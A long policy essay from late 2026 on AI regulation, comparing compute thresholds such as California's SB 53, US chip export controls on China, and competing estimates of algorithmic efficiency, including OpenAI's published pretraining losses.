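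The disclosure also exposes a weakness in the defence of compute thresholds as a filter. If the filter wrongly selects a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary test, but a dangerous model it misses goes untested, and nothing later in the process corrects the mistake. A good filter should therefore err on the side of selecting too many models, and the 10²⁶ threshold now selects too few. This supports a different threshold or an additional test, but leaves most of Heim and Koessler's reasoning intact.

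### Lowering or moving the line

Anthropic supported SB 53 and treated its threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects that the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most companies, because more of its models probably fall between the two.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a lower threshold would cover start-ups. A rough estimate of training costs gives his objection some support. The table is based on an assumed H100 rental price of $2 an hour and 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip.

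| Operations in the training run | H100 hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6×10²⁴ | 2.5 million | $5 million |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million |

A well-funded start-up could spend $14 million on a training run, but few could spend $139 million, so a threshold of 10²⁵ with no other test would reach many more companies. But Anthropic's proposal applies only to large developers, and SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If California lowered its threshold and changed nothing else, a start-up above 10²⁵ would have to produce only the simpler transparency report, and legislators could exempt it from that too.

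The more serious limitation is that better algorithms would erode the lower number too, so lawmakers would soon have to change it again.

California's Department of Technology is due to review the state's definitions in a report by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only make recommendations. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the AI Act's threshold itself, which should be faster than passing a new law.

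Indexing the threshold automatically would be faster still, but someone would have to choose what it follows. A threshold that rose with the largest training runs would leave efficient frontier models even further below it. To lower it as algorithms became more efficient, officials would need a reliable measure of that efficiency. A third option is to cover the ten or twenty largest training runs each year. That would avoid a fixed compute threshold, but companies would have to report their training compute before anyone could rank the runs, and an unusually efficient model could still be left out.

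### Counting inference

Transformer suggests that laws could count compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference. Reinforcement learning is easy to include because it is part of training, and California already counts it. Inference compute is poorly suited to a legal definition because it depends on what customers do.

A common rule of thumb is that generating one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for each parameter a model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and generates a trillion tokens a day would therefore perform 2×10²³ operations daily and reach 10²⁶ after 500 days. Total inference compute mostly measures how popular a model is, so a popular homework assistant would cross the threshold, while a model that a small group of hackers used intensively for a week would stay far below it.

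A more useful rule would specify how much inference compute testers must use. Goemans and colleagues describe developers moving this way, from asking what a model can do to asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. For example, a law could require tests at the budget of a well-funded criminal group. This would reveal many inference gains before release, but only for models already selected for testing on other grounds. It would also miss methods invented later, unless the developer repeated the tests.

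### Testing capability directly

Some versions of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered models below the compute threshold if their capabilities were similar to those of models above it. A clause like that would cover efficient frontier models immediately. McCandlish argues that rules should account for what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of training runs.

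Under a capability threshold, a developer may need to test a model to find out whether the rules require testing. SB 53's instructions for revising its definitions show the advantages of a compute test. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A capability test does badly on the first two criteria. It does better on the third if an independent organisation runs it, although a developer who controls access could make the model look weaker than it is.

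To reduce the cost of testing, each developer could run a short set of standard problems partway through training, and only models above a certain score would need the full examination. Companies are also discussing pretraining loss as a measure, but Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Whatever the measure, screening works best alongside the compute threshold, as a second way for a model to come under the law. Regulators would then look at large training runs before they finished, and at small runs with surprising results soon afterwards.

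### Adding tests of company size

Company size is easier to establish because accountants already check revenue and spending. Companies want to grow, so a size test avoids the perverse incentive that Ball identified in compute thresholds. It also continues to cover large companies as algorithms improve.

SB 53 already has a company-size test, based on revenue, but uses it to narrow the law. A developer has the heavier duties only if it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a company whose models all fall below 10²⁶ operations is exempt from those duties regardless of its revenue. To cover such companies, legislators would have to make size sufficient on its own or combine it with a much lower compute threshold, as Anthropic proposes.

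Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation, it would cover any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. At the prices in the table, $5 million buys about 3.6×10²⁴ operations, so the bill would reach runs 28 times smaller than California's law does. The $100 million test would exempt most start-ups. Over time, the $5 million test would miss increasingly capable models, because cheaper chips and better algorithms both increase what that amount can buy. But the $100 million test would still cover a leading developer as long as it needs a large budget for experiments, staff and computing.

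California's advisers are moving towards broader coverage too. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that every AI company would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. This would avoid missing an efficient model from a known company, but it would also recreate the burden on start-ups that thresholds were meant to avoid, unless the standards are very light for companies with weak models.

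Combining a test of developer size with a compute threshold of around 10²⁵ FLOP seems the best available fix. The size test would cover large developers because of their budgets, and the compute threshold would cover smaller ones that attempt unusually large runs. Companies know both numbers in advance, and capability tests could then determine which of their models need restrictions. The combination would still miss a small developer with exceptionally efficient methods, and a state would struggle to enforce it against a foreign company that trains a model abroad and posts it online for anyone to download.

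## What can chip export controls still achieve?

A government can rarely enforce its safety laws on a developer in another country, but it can stop its own companies from selling chips to that developer. The United States began doing this to China in October 2022, mainly to slow China's military modernisation. Four years later, Chinese companies release models only months behind the leading American ones. The US government both loosened and tightened the controls in 2026.

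### What the controls cover in late 2026

The controls restrict AI chips, the fast memory that feeds them and the machines that make them. The main measure of a chip is its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The fast memory, called *high-bandwidth memory*, sits beside the processor and determines how quickly it can fetch a model's parameters. Restrictions on manufacturing equipment take longer to have an effect than a ban on chip sales, but they limit what Chinese factories can make. Factories can partly get round these equipment restrictions. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, describes how the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made unexpectedly advanced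 chips in 2022 by printing each pattern in several passes on older machines.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell chips to China in January 2026. Until then, it had presumed that it would refuse a licence for a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers must certify that they will ship no more than half as much of the product to China as to American customers, and that this will not delay any American order. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

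Few of the chips that BIS approved for export to China seem to have arrived. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), sellers asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, including some for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and were recorded as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). At about $25,000 each, that would be roughly 100,000 chips. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said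 these shipments would stop, Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that cloud access to a computer was not an export, so a data centre in Malaysia could rent a Chinese company chips that the company could not have bought. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, closes much of this gap. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim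 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a "significant volume" at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 750 H100s.

The same rule addresses smuggling by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to a news summary (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis*). At about 1.25 kilowatts each, that would be around 1.2 million H100s, more than all the chips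 BIS approved. The summary does not explain the method, and newer chips draw more power, so the number of chips could be much lower. Even half as many would make smuggling a major source of China's computing power.

### Four things a chip shortage can limit

A country short of chips may have to train smaller models, run fewer experiments, use fewer AIs as researchers or serve fewer customers. How much each of these matters depends on what drives AI progress.

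| Use of chips | What it needs | If progress is hardware-led | If progress is software-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Many chips with fast connections | Main limit | Less important as runs need fewer operations |
| Experiments | Many chips, which can be far apart | Important | Main limit |
| AI researchers | Chips with fast memory, which can be far apart | Minor | Main limit once AI does most of the research |
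| Service to users | Chips with fast memory, which can be far apart | Important, because revenue pays for more chips | Important mainly as a reserve for research |

Most arguments about export controls concern the largest training run. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. But Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. China could probably already match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips.

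Harithas expected this to change by 2030, when a single leading model might take millions of chips to train. Progress since then suggests that far fewer will be needed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, an amount 29,000 H100s can perform in 100 days. China could spare that many chips, although Anthropic's largest models may have needed more.

Experiments are harder to restrict because they can run in separate buildings. BIS's threshold for rented computing applies to one data centre, or to several that work as a unit. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of twenty unconnected sites without needing a licence under the new rule. Those 14,000 chips would be poorly suited to training one enormous model, but each site could perform about 2.4×10²⁴ operations in 100 days, enough for a great many small experiments. A limit on the total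 that each company rents worldwide would close this gap, but cloud providers would have to share information about their customers.

AI systems that do research can also run in scattered data centres, and memory limits them more than it limits training. To generate each token, a chip has to read the parameters that the model uses. If those parameters took up 100 gigabytes, a chip at the January rule's memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second could, in the simplest setup, produce at most 65 tokens a second in each conversation, however fast its processor was. The chip can serve many conversations at once, but each one takes up more memory. If AI systems did most of the research, controls on high-bandwidth memory would limit how much research a rival could do, as well as its products.

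A chip shortage may affect customers long before it affects research, because a company or government can move chips from serving customers to research. Suppose American developers use half their chips for research, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, while China uses 90 percent of its chips for research. On CSIS's figures, America would have 3.1 times as many chips as China in total but only 1.7 times as many for research. China would lose revenue and adopt AI more slowly, but those losses would matter less in a short burst of software progress than in a long contest to build data centres.

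### How software crosses borders without chips

None of these limits stops a rival from using methods that somebody else discovered. The simplest way to learn such methods is from publications. A few pages are enough to describe a better training method, and even an announcement that a model has a new ability gives other developers reason to look for a way to achieve it. Chinese companies have published many of their methods, so ideas also spread out of China this way.

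With *open weights*, the recipient doesn't even have to pay for training. The best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, so here too the United States receives at least as much as it provides. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put export controls on some models' weights, but no administration enforced it. BIS formally withdrew most of the rule in November, including the export classification for model weights.

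Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that companies never write down. An engineer who has watched hundreds of experiments fail knows which ones a new employer can skip. That knowledge can save a rival with few chips a lot of experiment compute.

Theft can give a rival the methods, the finished model or both. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But a country that stole the world's best model for automating AI research could run only as many copies as its chips allowed, so chip controls keep some of their value even after a theft.

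*Distillation* trains one model on another's answers and requires no other access to that model. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost a developer $20,000. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on those answers would take 1.2×10²¹ operations, which 35 H100s could perform in a day. The chips running the other model produce the answers, so a developer abroad who buys the answers is in effect importing American computing power.

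Distillation works best when the student model is already capable, and it rarely takes the student far beyond its teacher. It also does not reveal how the teacher's developer found its methods. Companies can block suspicious accounts and hide a model's reasoning, but they still have to sell its answers, which can be used for distillation. How well companies and governments could protect the methods themselves is a separate question.

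### The gap between American and Chinese models

The gap between the leading American and Chinese models in 2026 seems to be months rather than years, though no single measurement settles the question. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, which is a reasonable guide because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) describes the Chinese model GLM-5 as similar to leading American systems in coding, and reports that its developer used only Chinese chips.

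*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that Tencent and DeepSeek trained state-of-the-art models on chips that complied with export controls. Many critics take such results as proof that the controls have failed, but DeepSeek's success is better evidence that the first controls were badly designed than that chips don't matter. Chips could comply and still be powerful. The H800, which Nvidia designed for China after the first controls, calculated about as fast as an H100 and mainly had slower connections to other chips. CSIS counts 790,000 H800s and similar chips that reached China before Washington banned them in 2023. GLM-5 is stronger evidence against the controls, because its developer apparently did not need American chips at all.

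Nobody can observe how far apart the two countries would be if the controls had never existed. Perhaps Chinese companies would be level or ahead. The chip shortage may also have pushed them to find more efficient methods, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests. If so, the controls helped them as well as holding them back.

Copying makes the gap even harder to interpret. If Chinese developers can reproduce an American advance within six months, the gap in released models will stay at around six months whether they have a third or a tenth as many chips. The chip shortage would instead mean higher prices, slower service and fewer AI systems doing research. Comparing the best released models also leaves out any models that companies keep for internal use.

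A gap that stays constant in months can also be a growing gap in ability. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the leader's methods are 1.7 times as efficient as those of a developer six months behind. If efficiency grows thirtyfold a year, they are 5.5 times as efficient. Tracking how Chinese companies divide their chips between research and customers, especially after the February deadline for rented computing, would provide better evidence about the controls.

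### Is a chip lead worth more when software improves faster?

Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders in compute could run the most AI researchers. This suggests an argument for keeping the controls even if software comes to drive progress, because each chip would then support more research and an existing lead in chips would be worth more.

Suppose America has three times as many research chips as China. While people do the research, and both countries have equally good people, algorithmic efficiency triples each year in both, so America's advantage in effective compute stays threefold. Then AI systems take over, and the number of researchers depends on the number of chips. America would have three times as many researchers, but they would not work three times as fast, because they would often duplicate one another's work. If research speed grows with the square root of the number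 of researchers, American research would be 1.7 times as fast as Chinese research. In a year when Chinese efficiency tripled, American efficiency would grow 6.7-fold. After two years, America's advantage in effective compute would be fifteenfold.

That calculation assumes neither country learns from the other. If China instead copied every American method after a fixed delay, America's advantage would be three multiplied by the efficiency gained during the delay.

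| American efficiency gain per year | America's advantage if China copies after six months | If China copies after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 30× | 16 | 4.0 |

Faster progress makes America's advantage about three times as large with a six-month delay, but adds little to its original advantage in chips with a one-month delay. An American laboratory that cannot keep its methods secret would therefore lose most of the extra value of its chips.

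Secret methods could also work against America. If efficiency grows thirtyfold a year, having three times as many chips equals about four months of algorithmic progress. If Chinese researchers found an important method first and kept it secret for six months, America's extra chips would not make up for it. The argument therefore holds only if chips largely determine who makes discoveries, and the evidence on how much compute researchers need to invent new algorithms is mixed.

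Timing also matters, because export controls affect only the chips a country adds to its stock. The 879,000 approved chips would increase China's stock, as estimated by CSIS, by 19 percent. Its computing power would grow by a larger percentage, because an H200 is several times as fast as the H20, the weaker chip that makes up much of that stock. If a burst of software progress lasted only a year, a ban imposed halfway through would change little, so any lead in chips would have to exist before the burst began.

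### Tightening, loosening or combining controls

CSIS's case for widening the compute gap is strongest if hardware drives progress. Harithas accepts that China can assemble competitive clusters in the short run from smuggled, modified and domestic chips. The controls are meant to raise the minimum scale needed to compete until such clusters are no longer enough. Software-led acceleration lowers that minimum, and Harithas identifies compute-efficient algorithms as the obvious way for China to get around the controls. A wider gap would still limit how many experiments and AI researchers China could run, even if it no longer kept China out of frontier training.

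Brookings argued in February 2026 that AI progress had plateaued, and that tight controls made little sense if superintelligence was not close. The plateau claim is now out of date. A narrower version of the argument still holds, because if bigger training runs matter less, denying China the chips for them achieves less. But Brookings treated the end of easy gains from scaling as the end of rapid progress, and did not consider that AI systems might speed up research using the same chips. If they do, selling China H200s would increase its research capacity. Brookings makes a sounder commercial argument, that controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to increasingly capable Chinese ones. A government has to weigh that lasting commercial loss against a lead in AI that may matter most over a few months.

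Chatham House argues that any single control will fail, and would combine compute thresholds with checks on cloud customers and limits on who can query advanced models and how much. This combination deals much better with software-led progress, because query limits make distillation harder and cloud checks can reveal a company that spreads its experiments across many providers. But these measures don't restrict models that people can already download. They also need allies to adopt the same rules, which is difficult when Washington loosens its own in January and tightens them in November.

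None of the three approaches can restrict every military use of AI. Gupta and Reddie describe Ukrainian forces using models with only millions of parameters, on small processors about 14 times less powerful than an H200. They also describe a Chinese-made dataset for training a system to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A country can build such systems with chips that nobody could realistically keep from it. The controls can therefore achieve their original aim of slowing China's armed forces only for weapons and planning that depend on very large models.

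## Can hardware gains be told apart from software gains?

How long a compute threshold lasts and how much a chip ban slows a rival depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Researchers have to infer this rate from what developers achieve with a given amount of compute, and their estimates range from about 2 times a year to about 60 times a year. If a capability today needs 100 times the compute a limit allows, the limit would block it for about six and a half years at the low rate and little more than one year at the high rate.

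### Four ways to measure better methods

The best-known estimate comes from fitting one equation to hundreds of published models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learned from. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of 50 percent, its loss on that word is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. The law is

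L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a billion parameters in 2023 count for more than a billion in 2015. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so growth in these factors proportionally reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. They fitted the equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

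This approach needs only published results, so it can cover the past decade. But it assumes that everyone's methods are equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation can't separate the effects of compute and methods on loss. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the paper's authors, concedes that this criticism, from Parker Whitfill, is potentially devastating, because the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of the equation with different scaling exponents, and these fitted almost as well. The historical data therefore can't show whether better methods helped everyone equally or helped large training runs more.

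Experiments can measure software gains directly. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older one, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. This shows how much compute each innovation saved, but it only works for innovations that researchers can rebuild, at model sizes they can afford to train. They also have to tune the old version as carefully as the new one for the comparison to be fair. For example, researchers long thought that SGD, an older training procedure, was inherently bad for transformers, until a team found settings that made it work nearly as well as newer procedures.

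Multiplying the separate savings from each improvement since the LSTM gives a 21.7-fold cut in compute, but together the improvements cut it only 7.9-fold. Some of them evidently address the same problem, so the saving attributed to each depends on which others are already in place.

In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times, while the 2024 equation implies 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Extrapolating to runs of about 10²² FLOP raised their total to 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, which closes most of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and data supply 88 percent of that logarithmic gain. But the LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

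Another kind of experiment compares whole recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. Using the 2019 recipe with 2025 data shows how much data improved, and using the 2025 recipe with 2019 data shows how much models improved. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a log scale, about two thirds of the progress came from data. The two kinds of improvement hardly interacted, since adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

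Patel and Han could not compare these models by loss, because loss depends on the text a model has learned from. They used ten fairly easy tests instead, which made the results noisier. The experiment's small scale is a bigger concern, since 10¹⁹ FLOP is a millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Filtering out bad text helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but strict filtering may harm a large model because it needs so much text. Many model improvements also made very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a small experiment does not measure that benefit. Data's share of progress could therefore be much smaller in frontier models.

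These three methods measure pretraining and leave out most of what developers do afterwards. Newer estimates therefore start from benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is now the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that link their tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses this method.

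A researcher can then pick a capability level, find the least training compute any model has needed to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. This method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, and it requires training compute figures that leading companies rarely publish. Its estimates can also be unreliable because few models fall near any one level. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and, by Epoch AI's estimate, took about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that comparison to a full year implies that efficiency would increase more than 240 million times.

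### Why the estimates differ so much

| Source | Method | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Old and new recipes | Data and models at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining, then extrapolation | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index | Mostly pretraining | 6×, or 20× with a different fit |
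| Scher, 2025 | Capability index | All training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

The figure for Patel and Han comes from the product of their two gains, which is 44 times over six years. The highest figures come from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher measured *catch-up progress*, or how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. The estimate was 16 times a year at the median capability level and about 60 times a year when averaged with weights that Scher chose. *Frontier progress*, the improvement that new methods bring to the largest training runs, can be much slower, because followers can copy the leader's methods and train on its model's answers.

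Distillation can make catch-up progress look dramatic, because some of the hardware spending behind it gets measured as software improvement. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. Researchers usually count only the student's compute and not the teacher's, so the student appears more than thirty times as efficient. Synthetic data can have the same effect, because the models that generate it also use compute.

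The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and kinds of training. The 2024 scaling-law estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and stops in 2023, just before reasoning models made that kind of training much more important. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some tests.

Several estimates fall close to 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 result with a guess of about 4 times by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 times based on the falling prices of open models. Epoch AI also compares gpt-oss-20b, a recent OpenAI model, with GPT-3. The two took about the same training compute, but the newer model did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. But Epoch AI's best guess for all kinds of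 training is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

A government should choose the estimate that fits its rule. If it wants to know how soon developers could train a dangerous ability using less compute than a threshold, it needs the catch-up rate, including distillation, because an attacker can use a distilled model no matter who paid to train the teacher model. That rate would greatly overstate the leading companies' software progress if the government wants to know how much a compute freeze would slow them, because they have nobody ahead of them to copy.

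### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Outsiders have to guess at most of these numbers, so data from a leading company should help. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses, which companies usually keep secret, for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

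A loss curve reflects effective compute, so it can't show by itself whether compute or efficiency grew. Suppose that 0.6 of OpenAI's loss was still removable in February, and that this part shrinks in proportion to effective compute raised to the power −0.093, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small transformers. Ten times as much effective compute would then lower loss by 0.12, about as much as nine months at the new rate. The curve would look the same whether OpenAI used ten times the compute, methods ten times as efficient, or 3.2 times the compute with methods 3.2 times as efficient.

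The next tenfold increase would lower loss by only 0.09. If effective compute grows steadily, loss should therefore fall ever more slowly, so a sevenfold speed-up needs to be explained.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the ordinary human research it had built up and then used its spare compute for several larger runs. Research need not have sped up at all. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

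The delay seems to explain part of the jump. At METR's two rates, loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026, a period of two slow years and nine fast months. That averages 0.06 a year, less than half the new rate but nearly three times the old one. The rest could come from larger training runs or from faster improvement in methods, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without the compute figures for each run.

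The measurement could also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later speed-up look too large. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts his explanation. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. A training set with more code could also have lowered the loss on OpenAI's code without helping as much elsewhere.

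Kaplan has also published Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits a delay specific to OpenAI. But the two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

The capability indices show no matching break in early 2026, which complicates matters further. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, in a METR research note of December 5. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer before answering. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks while its pretraining loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from longer reasoning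 in some years and mostly from pretraining in others, which would keep the index on a steady trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports.

Earlier OpenAI models fit this explanation. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, that gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so loss alone would not have shown most of the company's progress in that time.

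Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models depend on hardware as well as software, because reasoning takes inference compute and reinforcement learning takes training compute. Within a few months, companies had increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and taught models to reason at length, so the data can't separate the effects. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools.

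Comparing companies helps a little. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once and by a similar amount, so both accelerations may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, adopted a year later at Anthropic. Many people instead credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research.

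### Why there is more than one correct split

Even a regulator with perfect data would have trouble defining the split between hardware and software gains if better methods save more compute in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3×10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute has grown tenfold. Physical compute tripled, so the new methods seem to account for the remaining factor of 3.3.

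Now suppose the company tries its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. The result matches what the old methods would achieve with 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, so the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. The remaining factor of four is attributed to the extra compute, although the company used only three times as much.

| Which change comes first | Credit to compute | Credit to methods | Methods' share of logarithmic growth |
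|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 3× | 3.3× | 52% |
| New methods | 4× | 2.5× | 40% |

Both rows describe the same two models, and the gains in each row multiply to ten. The rows differ because part of the gain appears only when the new methods and the larger run are combined, so it can be credited to either. Averaging the two rows would be a reasonable convention, but the average would not answer a policy question. For example, a government that wants to know what would have happened under a freeze on compute needs the 2.5 figure.

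Over longer periods, the measured efficiency gain can differ greatly depending on whether compute grows or stays fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses projections by Gundlach and colleagues for 2017 to 2025. In these, efficiency improved 21,400-fold (3.5-fold a year) if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold (1.9-fold a year) if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

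Davidson expects the distortion to be much smaller in practice. AI companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months or a year earlier, and compute grows only modestly in that time. In the invented example, the choice of method changes the answer from 3.3 to 2.5, which matters, but progress is fast either way. The distortion is worst in long historical studies that compare today's methods with those of a decade ago.

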